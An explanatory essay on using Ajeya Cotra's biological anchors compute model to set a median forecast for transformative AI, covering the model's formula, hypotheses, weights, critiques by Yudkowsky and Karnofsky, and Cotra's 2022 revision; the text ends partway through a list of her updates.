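# Using one quantitative model to anchor the median forecast for transformative AI, and how critics test such anchors

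## What an arrival forecast is and what it means to anchor one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. People who work on the risks of AI use such forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Some forecasters arrive at a date by weighing many loose considerations, while others start from the output of a single quantitative model and adjust it.

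The most famous model used as such an anchor comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used the computation performed by brains and evolution to estimate how much it would take to train an AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and arrived at a date of about 2050. Forecasters have argued ever since over whether a date derived this way should be the median of anyone's forecast.

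### A probability for each year

A careful forecaster usually gives a curve rather than a single year. For every future year, the curve shows the probability that the event will have happened by then. It can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. The **median** is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, so the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen by that year as to happen later or never.

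In 2022, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a visual guide to Cotra's report that includes several points from her combined curve. The last column below is calculated by subtraction.

| Year | Chance of arrival by then | Added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 8% | |
| 2031 | 10% | 2 points |
| 2050 | about 47% | 37 points |
| 2052 | 50% | 3 points |
| 2100 | about 78% | 28 points |

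The median is 2052, which Cotra rounds to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. Others report the same result with slightly different dates. Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), gives about 50% by 2055, and Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) uses 2053. These differences are small compared with the width of the curve, which passes 10% in 2031 and does not reach 90% this century.

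The table also shows how much a median leaves out. The cumulative probability rises about two percentage points a year between 2031 and 2050, but only about 0.6 a year between 2052 and 2100, so the most likely years come before the median and a long tail follows it. Some 22% of the probability falls after 2100 or on "never". The possibility of "never" is a good reason to quote medians, because an average arrival date makes no sense if the event may not occur, whereas a median only requires half the probability to fall on actual dates. Two people can share a median of 2050 and still disagree about much else, including whether the next ten years are dangerous.

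A single outcome also can't easily refute a median. According to Karnofsky's summary, Cotra's curve passes 10% by 2036. Arrival in that year would surprise someone who held her forecast, but events with a one-in-ten probability do happen. The probabilities also depend on what the forecaster knows, which the table doesn't show. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a sharp critic of Cotra's, points out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that such a curve describes the forecaster's ignorance rather than an objective frequency, so someone who knows more may reasonably hold a narrower one.

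### What is supposed to arrive

Cotra defines **transformative AI** (TAI) as software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution had. World economic growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, so she requires TAI to be able to speed growth up tenfold again. The world economy now grows by 2 or 3% a year. If TAI were used wherever it was profitable, the economy would grow by 20 to 30% a year and more than double in four years. This is an extreme standard, because most economists do not consider even 6% growth plausible this century.

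**Artificial general intelligence** (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Unlike TAI, which is defined by its effects, AGI is defined by what it can do, and people disagree about exactly what counts. The company OpenAI defines it as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". In January 2026, Cotra reported in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the policy writer Dean Ball thought one current model, Claude Opus 4.5, had basically met that definition. She and many others disagreed. Many writers also use AGI loosely to mean TAI. Yudkowsky and Alexander, for example, both discuss Cotra's 2050 as a date for AGI, though strictly it is a date for TAI.

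One person can consistently hold different medians for AGI and TAI. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, takes AGI to mean AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then adds a "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do those jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives that gap a 50% chance of lasting less than ten years and a 25% chance of lasting less than three. He compares it to the spread of personal computers, which took about twenty years to reach the jobs where they were already invaluable. Anyone who dates TAI by measured economic growth will therefore place it some way after AGI. *Timelines to Transformative AI* makes the same distinction between TAI that exists in a laboratory and TAI that enough people have adopted to change society.

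Cotra's definition does not fit neatly on either side of that line. It assumes that AI is adopted wherever adoption is profitable, so slow adoption by offices would not by itself delay TAI in her sense. TAI could still arrive later than AI that can do every desk job, because such an AI may not be able to run mines, power plants and chip factories, which tenfold growth probably also needs. TAI might even come first under Karnofsky's version, which is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. A system could conceivably do that while remaining poor at other intellectual work.

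Such distinctions matter more as the expected date gets closer. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence later in 2026 that when someone's timeline is only a few years long, a change of definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". She uses three milestones for AI research. At "adequacy", AI systems could make some progress without any human researchers. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow research more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", research would speed up if the people left. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more. All three are dates for "automated AI research", but the last is more than twice as far off as the first.

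The same caution applies to current medians. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. This is the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It is a much smaller change than the world economy growing at 20% a year, so comparing 2028 directly with 2050 would exaggerate the disagreement.

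### Computation and its units

Cotra's model is based on how much computation it takes to produce an AI system. Engineers train modern systems rather than writing out their abilities as instructions. In Karnofsky's example, they show a neural network a million photographs labelled "dog" or "cat", and after each guess a procedure adjusts the network's internal connections to make the right answer more likely next time. Larger networks need more arithmetic for every example, and harder tasks may need more examples or longer ones. Training a large model is therefore expensive, and a forecaster can measure that expense by the amount of arithmetic required.

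The unit of computation is the **FLOP**, one arithmetic operation by a computer. A training run uses a total number of FLOP, while the speed of a machine (or, by analogy, of a brain) is a rate in FLOP per second. A machine that performs 10^15 FLOP per second would need about ten years to perform 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is roughly what OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took to train. In practice, many chips share the work and finish far sooner.

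An **order of magnitude** is a factor of ten. Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about eight times as much as GPT-3, or slightly less than one order of magnitude more. Forecasters use these units because computing trends are exponential. If the available computation doubles every year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand shifts the predicted date by only ten years. Forecasting from a quantity that nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand is therefore more reasonable than it sounds.

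Researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less computation, which is called algorithmic progress. **Effective compute** accounts for this by multiplying the amount of computation by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. Astral Codex Ten gives a recent example using Epoch's figures. The computation available to developers for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit about 3 times as productive each year, so effective compute has grown nearly elevenfold a year, or roughly one order of magnitude. At that rate, a gap of six orders of magnitude would close in about six years. If effective compute only doubled each year, closing the same gap would take about twenty years.

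Cotra's date comes from this type of calculation and depends on when the computation required for TAI, as measured with 2020 algorithms, becomes affordable.

### Two senses of "anchor"

Cotra uses "biological anchor" to mean a quantity from biology, such as the computation a brain performs, that stands in for the unknown amount of computation TAI needs. "Anchoring a forecast" has a different meaning, and people use the phrase in two ways.

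An anchor can be a reference estimate that a forecaster deliberately chooses and then adjusts. Cotra does this in her own report, in a passage that Alexander reproduces. She needed a rate of algorithmic progress but had, by her own account, done very little research on it. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every 16 months. She took such figures as "anchoring points" and lengthened them, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but cannot yet do the same for TAI. Her model used a halving time of two to three years. She added that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment, and that some readers would want to move the number the other way. Alexander thinks this estimate is where the forecast went wrong. Because Cotra stated both her starting point and her reasons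 for adjusting it, readers can dispute either one.

People then used the whole report the same way. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky calls the method the "biggest non-trust-based input" to his thinking about timelines, meaning the biggest that didn't rely on deferring to someone else's judgment. In his lay summary, he says his own best guesses are similar to the report's. Forecasters have continued to use anchors that aren't based on biology. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes using "time horizon anchors" to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. An AI's time horizon, as the evaluation organisation METR measures it, is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the AI completes half the time.

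The other sense comes from psychology. The anchoring effect is the finding that people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even when it is irrelevant. Nobody chooses this kind of anchor, so nobody can defend it or give it up. A forecaster might reject every step of Cotra's report and still write down 2048 because they had seen the figure 2050. Yudkowsky hints at something like this when he complains that every second of attention to a bad biological figure makes the forecaster "stupider", but most of his argument concerns anchors that people choose. In his essay, written as a dialogue, a character named Humbali insists that forecasters who doubt their own models should, out of humility, centre their probability curves on the biological estimate. This is a claim about good reasoning that people can debate, but it takes experiments to find out whether seeing a number shifts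 forecasts without the forecaster noticing.

### The dispute over 2050

Cotra's report, dated July 2020, describes itself as a work in progress that does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Her announcement of it, *draft report on AI timelines*, warned that the particular estimates were "very much in flux". Yudkowsky's reply, in December 2021, challenged the use of the brain as an anchor rather than the particular estimates. The model assumed that a network equivalent to a brain would run at 10^16 operations per second and take 10^13 updates to train. "I don't think it's a valid anchor," Yudkowsky wrote of this calculation, and he denied that it should serve as "the median point of a wide uncertain distribution". He argued that the first AGI would use computation so differently from a brain that the comparison provides almost no information about the date. If he is right,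 widening the distribution does not help, because its median would still come from a bad comparison. Separately, he held, based on his own views about AI, that Cotra's timelines were too long.

Karnofsky replied that most of this critique targeted assumptions the report explicitly does not make. In 2026 Alexander wrote that many of Cotra's premises had held up remarkably well but that her headline date no longer looked plausible, with most current discussion focused on dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

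Participants do not always distinguish whether an estimator is valid (its inputs bear on when TAI will arrive), accurate (its dates fall near the truth), or influential (some forecaster's median would have been different without it). Validity and accuracy differ because an invalid method can land near the right year by luck, as Yudkowsky concedes of forecasters who spread their bets widely enough, and a valid one can miss by decades because of one bad input, as Alexander thinks Cotra's did. Influence has to be shown separately, and in 2022 Epoch AI could offer only an anecdotal report that the results had already informed work on AI governance.

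## How the biological anchors model turns computing power into a date

Cotra estimated the year in which a single project could afford the computation to train a "transformative model", meaning one AI model that would have the effects of TAI once people ran many copies of it. This is a narrower question than when TAI will arrive. The computation needed to train such a model falls over time as researchers improve their algorithms, while the amount a project can buy rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The forecast date is the year in which the two amounts meet.

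There are two reasons to base the forecast on computation, even though other things could also hold AI back. Epoch AI points out that many of the methods behind modern AI had existed for decades, and became competitive only when researchers had enough computation to run them at scale. Computation also has a standard unit, which the quality of data and ideas lacks. This second reason is partly about convenience, but a forecaster needs a quantity to extrapolate.

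### The crossing condition

The model needs four quantities:

- R, the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020;
- g(y), the factor by which better algorithms have cut that requirement by year y;
- p(y), the FLOP that one dollar buys in year y;
- s(y), the most that any project will spend on the computation for one training run in year y.

Training becomes affordable in the first year for which

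**p(y) × s(y) ≥ R ÷ g(y)**

Suppose a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, the largest training budget is $10 billion, and algorithms are four times as efficient as in 2020. A project with that budget can afford 10^28 FLOP, which is enough to train any model that would have needed up to 4 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020.

If R were a known number, this would give a single year. Cotra instead gives R a probability distribution, spread over some twenty orders of magnitude, and builds it from six hypotheses about what R resembles. Each hypothesis h has a weight w_h, its own distribution for R and its own rate of algorithmic progress. The probability that training is affordable by year y is therefore

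**P(y) = Σ w_h × Pr( R_h ≤ p(y) × s(y) × g_h(y) )**

For a given year, the model estimates how much computing power a project can afford, increases that figure to account for better algorithms, and calculates the share of the distribution for R that lies below the result.

For each year, the model uses single best guesses for prices, budgets and algorithmic gains, so the width of the final curve comes only from uncertainty about R. The curve doesn't reflect uncertainty about, for example, whether chip prices will halve every two years or every four. To see how much that matters, a reader has to run the model again with different numbers.

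### The cost of training a brain-sized network

Most of the probability goes to what Cotra calls the neural network hypotheses. Their common assumption is that a transformative model would do roughly as much arithmetic as a human brain and would otherwise resemble a scaled-up network of 2020. Its training cost is then

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the amount of arithmetic the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person would in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words, however fast the chips run. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second. She raises this by one order of magnitude because human designs are likely to be inferior, which gives 10^16 for F.

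P is the number of parameters, the values that a network adjusts during training. An ordinary network uses about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter to process each input. Cotra supposes that a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, a range she compares with the firing rate of synapses, the pace of speech and human reaction times. A model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centres her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

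The number of training examples, K × P^α, grows slightly more slowly than the number of parameters, P. With the values in Cotra's worked example, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, doubling the number of parameters raises the number of examples by about 74%. A network with 3 × 10^14 parameters then needs about 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or roughly two per parameter.

H is the **horizon length**, the amount of experience the model needs before it gets one useful piece of feedback. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback after every prediction, but one learning to run a company might get it only after years. All the arithmetic it does in the meantime counts towards a single training example.

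Cotra applies the formula to a much smaller system than TAI, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She imagines a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters, that runs at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and gets one piece of feedback per hour of play. Training it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Nobody was likely to spend that much on a model that learns video games quickly, so the lack of one was not strong evidence against the approach.

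For a brain-sized network, F × K × P^α is about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for every second of horizon length. A horizon of half a minute gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP, and a horizon of a year gives 2 × 10^38. Changing only the horizon can therefore move the estimate by six orders of magnitude. Cotra combines whole distributions rather than central values, and her medians are lower than these products, by a factor of about twenty for the half-minute horizon and two for the year.

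### How long is the horizon?

Cotra names horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty and finds everything from one second to several years plausible.

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how inefficient ordinary training is. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly any job. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while human professionals train for a few. Cotra thinks a model is unlikely to transform the economy by itself unless it can learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubts that researchers could write such a learning procedure by hand, so training would have to produce it, a process called meta-learning. Animals got their ability to learn from natural selection, where feedback comes about once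 a generation, so her naive default is a horizon of months or years.

Several things could make the training horizon much shorter. Trainers can reward behaviour they expect to bring benefits later, as adults do when they praise a small child for brushing its teeth. Researchers might train a model on short reasoning steps and then chain them together. Skill at short timescales may also make up for weakness at long ones. OpenAI's system for the game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

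One of Cotra's toy calculations shows that the effective horizon is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on a fraction, q, that nobody has measured. Suppose that a fraction q of the training examples goes to skills on the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 but 4.4 years if q is 0.2, which raises the computation needed for training by five orders of magnitude.

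She splits the range of horizon lengths into three hypotheses, each spanning three orders of magnitude. The short horizon runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium horizon from there to about 1.7 weeks, and the long horizon from there to 32 years.

### Genome, lifetime and evolution

The genome hypothesis keeps the training formula but replaces the number of parameters with 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, a much smaller search than one among all possible brains. The horizon is 1 to 32 years, and the median requirement is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra is sceptical that researchers could soon design anything so compact, because it would have to perform millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, while ordinary networks perform at most a hundred or so. She also notes that on this hypothesis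 the system that learns video games quickly would have cost only a few million dollars, yet researchers had tried various ways to achieve such learning without success.

For the lifetime hypothesis, Cotra multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by the billion seconds, or 32 years, that a person takes to reach peak productivity. The result is 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what AlphaStar used. She then raises it by a factor of 1,000, which she admits is somewhat arbitrary, because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime (about 100 lifetimes' worth for GPT-3) and babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution. She also draws on a brief comparison that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, made between human inventions and their natural counterparts. The inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run but cost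 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make, and training a model is more like making something than running it.

The evolution hypothesis counts the computation in all the nervous systems that led up to ours. Cotra assumes the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10^4 FLOP per second. With 10^21 such creatures alive at any time, over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP. This estimate is very rough, but it is meant to be near the top of the range. It implies that AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. Natural selection also did not limit population sizes to save computation, as an engineer would.

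Cotra also rules out the lowest amounts of computing power because nobody had built a transformative model with them. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that had been enough for a transformative model, some company would presumably have trained one. She therefore assigns zero probability to any requirement below 10^23 FLOP and applies a discount to higher amounts that fades out at 10^27. This removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution, moving its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, and about 10% of the short-horizon distribution.

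### The weights

Weighting the hypotheses is the least mechanical step, and Cotra says it depends on intuitions that differ from person to person. She starts with the hypotheses that require the most computing power, giving a 90% probability that the evolution amount or less would be enough, and an 80% probability that the long-horizon amount or less would. She then divides up the 80%, giving the largest share to the medium horizon because she thinks feedback, decomposition and similar techniques are more likely to shorten the naive horizon by two or three orders of magnitude than by five or six.

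| Hypothesis | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Halving time | Furthest it can fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
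| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – | – |

Epoch AI's guide swaps the weights of the short and long horizons and gives slightly different medians for them. The table follows Cotra's report.

The last row covers the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough with 2020 methods. Cotra could imagine someone defending 25% for it, but not 50% or more. She cannot say how much more computation would be needed in that case, so she assumes that TAI would not arrive this century, which she calls a somewhat conservative assumption. This keeps the curve from rising above 90% before 2100, whatever happens to chips and budgets. She accepts more disagreement about the 80%, and could see someone putting it at only a third.

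### Prices, budgets and algorithms

The remaining inputs are trends. Cotra projects them from 2025 because she expected spending to jump before then and grow more steadily afterwards.

Cotra assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. According to Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she weighed a recent slowdown against an older, faster trend that had lasted through several changes of hardware. She gave the slowdown more weight as a sign of diminishing returns, but was unwilling to project it over a period several times as long as the faster trend had lasted. She also allowed for chips specialised for AI and, later, technologies such as optical computing.

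Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years. As Hadshar explains, Cotra worked backwards to that rate by estimating what companies would pay for a whole project and how much of it would go on the final training run. The ceiling is 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, a share she based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Once spending reaches that ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year.

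The assumed algorithmic progress differs between hypotheses, as the table shows. Each halving time is longer than the 16 months that researchers had measured in image recognition, and each hypothesis has a limit on total progress. The hypotheses that require the most computation have the most room to improve, which makes sense if they describe the least efficient ways of building a mind.

### One hypothesis worked through

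The medium-horizon hypothesis has the largest weight, so it makes a good example. Its median requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. A dollar buys about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and, with prices halving every 2.5 years, 4 × 10^17 in 2025. A budget of $1 billion in 2025 therefore buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is short of the requirement by a factor of 75 million, or about 26 doublings.

Cheaper chips add 0.4 doublings a year, larger budgets 0.5, and better algorithms another 0.5. At the combined rate of 1.4 doublings a year, the gap would close in a little under 19 years. But spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of GDP before then, in about 2042 if the US economy produces $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year. The gap closes more slowly after that.

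| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^34 |
| 2035 | 6 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | 3 × 10^19 | $181 billion | 5 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 2044 | 8 × 10^19 | $426 billion | 3.3 × 10^31 | 4.1 × 10^31 |
| 2045 | 1 × 10^20 | $439 billion | 4.5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

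The affordable amount of computing power overtakes the required amount during 2044. (Cotra's own spending curve levels off gradually rather than abruptly, so her crossing would fall slightly later.) By 2045 the requirement has also fallen a thousandfold, the most the model allows. For this hypothesis, that limit on algorithmic progress matters more than the speed of progress. If algorithms halved the requirement every 16 months rather than every two years, they would reach the limit sooner, but the crossing would come less than a year earlier.

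By the same arithmetic, available computing power reaches the median requirement of the lifetime hypothesis in about 2029 and that of the short horizon in about 2037. It reaches the requirements of the genome hypothesis and the medium horizon in the same year, 2044, because the genome requirement is lower but falls more slowly. The long horizon follows in about 2063. Evolution follows around 2078, but only if chip prices keep halving until they reach their limit.

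The evolution hypothesis requires thirteen orders of magnitude more computing power than the lifetime hypothesis, but because the trends are exponential, they reach the two requirements only about fifty years apart.

### What comes out

When all six distributions are weighted and combined, the model gives a 46% probability that the computation needed for TAI will be affordable by 2050, according to Hadshar's account, or 47% according to Epoch AI's guide, a negligible difference. The guide and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* both give 2052 as the median date for affordability. Cotra had to make a further judgment to reach her own forecast for TAI itself.

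The overall median comes eight years after the crossing worked out above because the model also gives weight to hypotheses that imply later dates. In 2044, half of the medium-horizon hypothesis's distribution still requires more computing power than anyone can afford. The long-horizon and evolution hypotheses have added little probability by then, and the last 10% of the weight never adds any.

The ceilings also explain the long tail after the median. While budgets are growing freely, the gap closes at up to 1.4 doublings a year. Once budgets are tied to GDP and algorithms have reached their limit, only falling chip prices and economic growth still close it, at about 0.44 doublings a year. Closing a tenfold gap takes a little over two years at the first rate and seven and a half years at the second.

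Cotra also ran the model with conservative and aggressive settings, which gave medians of about 2090 and 2040. The settings differ in more than one respect; for example, in the conservative version, the largest training run of 2025 costs $300 million instead of $1 billion. Both years also appear in Hadshar's article with other meanings. There, 2090 is the model's median when some inputs come from a forecasting tournament, and 2040 is the personal median that Cotra adopted in 2022.

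### The least researched inputs

Ajeya Cotra had focused on the structure of the framework, so the estimates were still changing when she circulated the draft. Karnofsky relied on the result, but he saw the number of assumptions and uncertain estimates as a weakness.

Cotra says some of her inputs are much weaker than others. She thought hardest about the three neural network hypotheses, investigated the other three only briefly, and spent the least time on evolution. This has a limited effect on the median, because the evolution hypothesis has a weight of 10% and its computing requirement is so large that changing it by a factor of ten in either direction would mostly affect the forecast for the second half of the century.

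The estimate of algorithmic progress is more worrying, because she had spent very little time on it and algorithmic progress closes as much of the gap each year as growing budgets do. The limits on progress are also guesses, and the medium-horizon example shows how much the forecast can depend on them.

Hadshar reports that Cotra considered her forecast of hardware prices the least robust of all her forecasts, and particularly unreliable after 2040. The model depends on it most in those years. Cheaper chips account for somewhat less than a third of the progress in closing the gap between available and required computing power in the late 2030s, and about nine tenths after budgets and algorithms reach their ceilings.

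## How the model's output became a stated median

The model's 2052 is close to Cotra's own median of about 2050, but the model's date is for affordable computation and Cotra's is for TAI itself. TAI could arrive well before 2052 if somebody finds a cheaper method, or well after if the companies that can afford the computation lack the data or the permission to use it.

### From affordable computation to TAI

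The model covers only one route to TAI, which Cotra called the "big model path": a project trains one enormous network using methods much like those of 2020. She argued that by the time somebody can afford this route, somebody will plausibly take it or have already found a cheaper one, but she did not claim that TAI would come this way. The cheaper route might be a new kind of AI unrelated to current machine learning, or a range of separate technologies that together transform the economy. The chance that at least one route has succeeded by a given year cannot be lower than the chance that a particular route has. If the model's probabilities are right for the big model path, they are therefore too low for TAI in general, and the model's date is too late.

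This reasoning assumes that a project succeeds as soon as it can pay for the computation. Real projects also need training data, reliability tests, and sometimes approval from regulators. Cotra expected these obstacles to matter most in the near term, because a few years is too short to build up whatever is missing. She thought the model would overestimate the chance of TAI by 2025 and underestimate the chance by 2075, since researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

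Cotra's corrections make the curve steeper, so it should start below the model's output and end above it. If the two cross near 50%, the median stays about the same, but the argument doesn't establish where they cross. The median moves later if data and testing typically delay projects by five years and unknown routes become likely only after 2060, and earlier if unknown routes are already likely in the 2030s. Cotra thought it most reasonable to treat the model's output as "a rough central estimate". She admitted that she was mentally combining many considerations that a fully principled analysis would handle separately. Some of her technical advisers still thought the probabilities were on the low side, partly because they gave more weight to the hypotheses that require less compute.

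Cotra also did not try to model outside events that might halt AI research. One reader of her later work considered this a serious omission, because chip factories cost billions of dollars and governments can easily control them. If regulation delayed progress by 20 years, every forecast that ignored it would look bad in hindsight. Her 2050 median therefore applies to a world where AI development continues more or less as usual.

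### Karnofsky's soft bound

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the complaints he has heard about Cotra's model but still relies on it. He thinks it unlikely that developers will build TAI through one giant run of trial and error. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first, attract money, generate data, and gradually broaden until some combination can automate enough of science. He contrasts Cotra's model with climate models, which are meant to estimate every major influence on temperature. Hers leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so it can't be used to identify the most likely year.

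Karnofsky instead uses the model to set a soft upper bound, a date by which transformative AI (TAI) will probably, but not certainly, have arrived. On the model's trends, a project in 2060 could afford to train networks ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt even once. Developers would also have had 40 years to improve their algorithms and collect data, about as long as between the Apple IIe and his essay. By 2100, a project could afford as many computations as all the animals in history have performed. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by 2060 and significantly surprised if it had not arrived by 2100. He also gives the range of probabilities he could sympathise with in other people.

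| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

A bound like this is most useful to people who start from the common intuition that TAI is nowhere close and can be ignored. Suppose someone gives it a 5% chance this century. If they accept that even a very expensive kind of training run becomes affordable around 2060, they have to account for the other 95%. They could say that such training would fail however much computation it received. Or they could say that some other obstacle would hold out for another forty years, against companies with strong incentives to remove it. Either might be true, but 95% is a lot of confidence to place in them. (Yudkowsky does think that the training would probably fail, although he expects some other method to get there sooner.)

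The bound gives much less guidance to someone who already expects TAI in the 2030s, because arrival in 2035 is consistent with arrival by 2060. Karnofsky accepted this in his exchange with Yudkowsky, writing that the report gives people who have other grounds for short timelines no positive argument for changing their minds.

Karnofsky still had to turn his bound into a median. On most topics, he takes "I'd be mildly surprised if this didn't happen" to mean a 60–65% chance that it will. For transformative AI, he thought there was a significant burden of proof, so he lowered the figure to 50%, which made 2060 his median.

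His stated probabilities allow a rough check on the size of that adjustment. They rise from 10% in 2036 to 50% in 2060, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. If his unadjusted curve rose at the same rate, it would cross 50% six to nine years earlier, between 2051 and 2054, as it does in Cotra's model. The calculation is only approximate because his 10% for 2036 was a minimum. Most of the difference between his median and the model's may therefore come from the burden of proof, which he set by intuition. He said that he and Cotra both tend to adjust conservatively for this reason, and that he does so more than she does.

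### One report, medians decades apart

Karnofsky also told Yudkowsky that he knew several people whose readings of the report had led them to medians of 15 years or less (2036 at the latest, counting from 2021). The same report therefore informed medians of 2036 or earlier, 2050 and 2060.

A reader can get a median in the late 2030s without changing any of the model's trends, by putting nearly all the weight on the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses. A small allowance for unknown routes makes the median earlier still. Karnofsky's own ranges are even wider. Just inside them are both a person who gives TAI a 50% chance by 2036 and a person who gives it 25% by 2060 and 33% by 2100, whose median is in the next century or never.

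If a forecaster relies on biological anchors, readers can therefore infer a good deal about which questions the forecaster has tried to answer, such as how long the training horizon is and how fast chips get cheaper, but little about which year they chose. Showing that 2050 is wrong refutes one set of inputs and one way of translating them into a median, and people who used the same framework to reach 2035 may feel vindicated. A forecaster also can't defend a particular year just by pointing to the care that went into the framework.

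Even Cotra's own median was only loosely tied to her model. She later recalled that her all-things-considered view in 2020 was close to the model's results, mainly because no other approach to the question gave her a strong reason to depart from them. But her probabilities varied a lot depending on the day and how the question was framed.

### The revision of 2022

Two years after finishing the draft, Cotra moved her median ten years earlier (*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, August 2022).

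| Chance of TAI | Year in the 2020 forecast | Year in the 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Her probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which tripled the odds from 0.18 to 0.54. This implies that what she had observed and worked out since 2020 was three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

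Her list of reasons is roughly in order of importance, and the first is that she changed what she was forecasting. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest of science. In her simplified example, human researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, but only one once they had AI developers that made the field ten times as fast. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and AI research seemed to her to suit training with short horizons.

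The second reason follows from the first. Cotra's case for long horizons had assumed that a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that developers could train this ability cheaply, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need it. An inefficient learner with a lot of practice at coding might speed up AI research enough to be transformative. In the model, this moves weight from the medium horizon to the short one, whose median requirement becomes affordable about seven years earlier.

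Some of her other changes were adjustments to the model's inputs:

- She gave significant weight to a training run much like that of a language model, scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Such a run gets feedback about once per subjective second, whereas the short-horizon hypothesis had averaged 32 seconds. That cuts the computation by a factor of about 32, which is worth three or four years while budgets are still growing freely.
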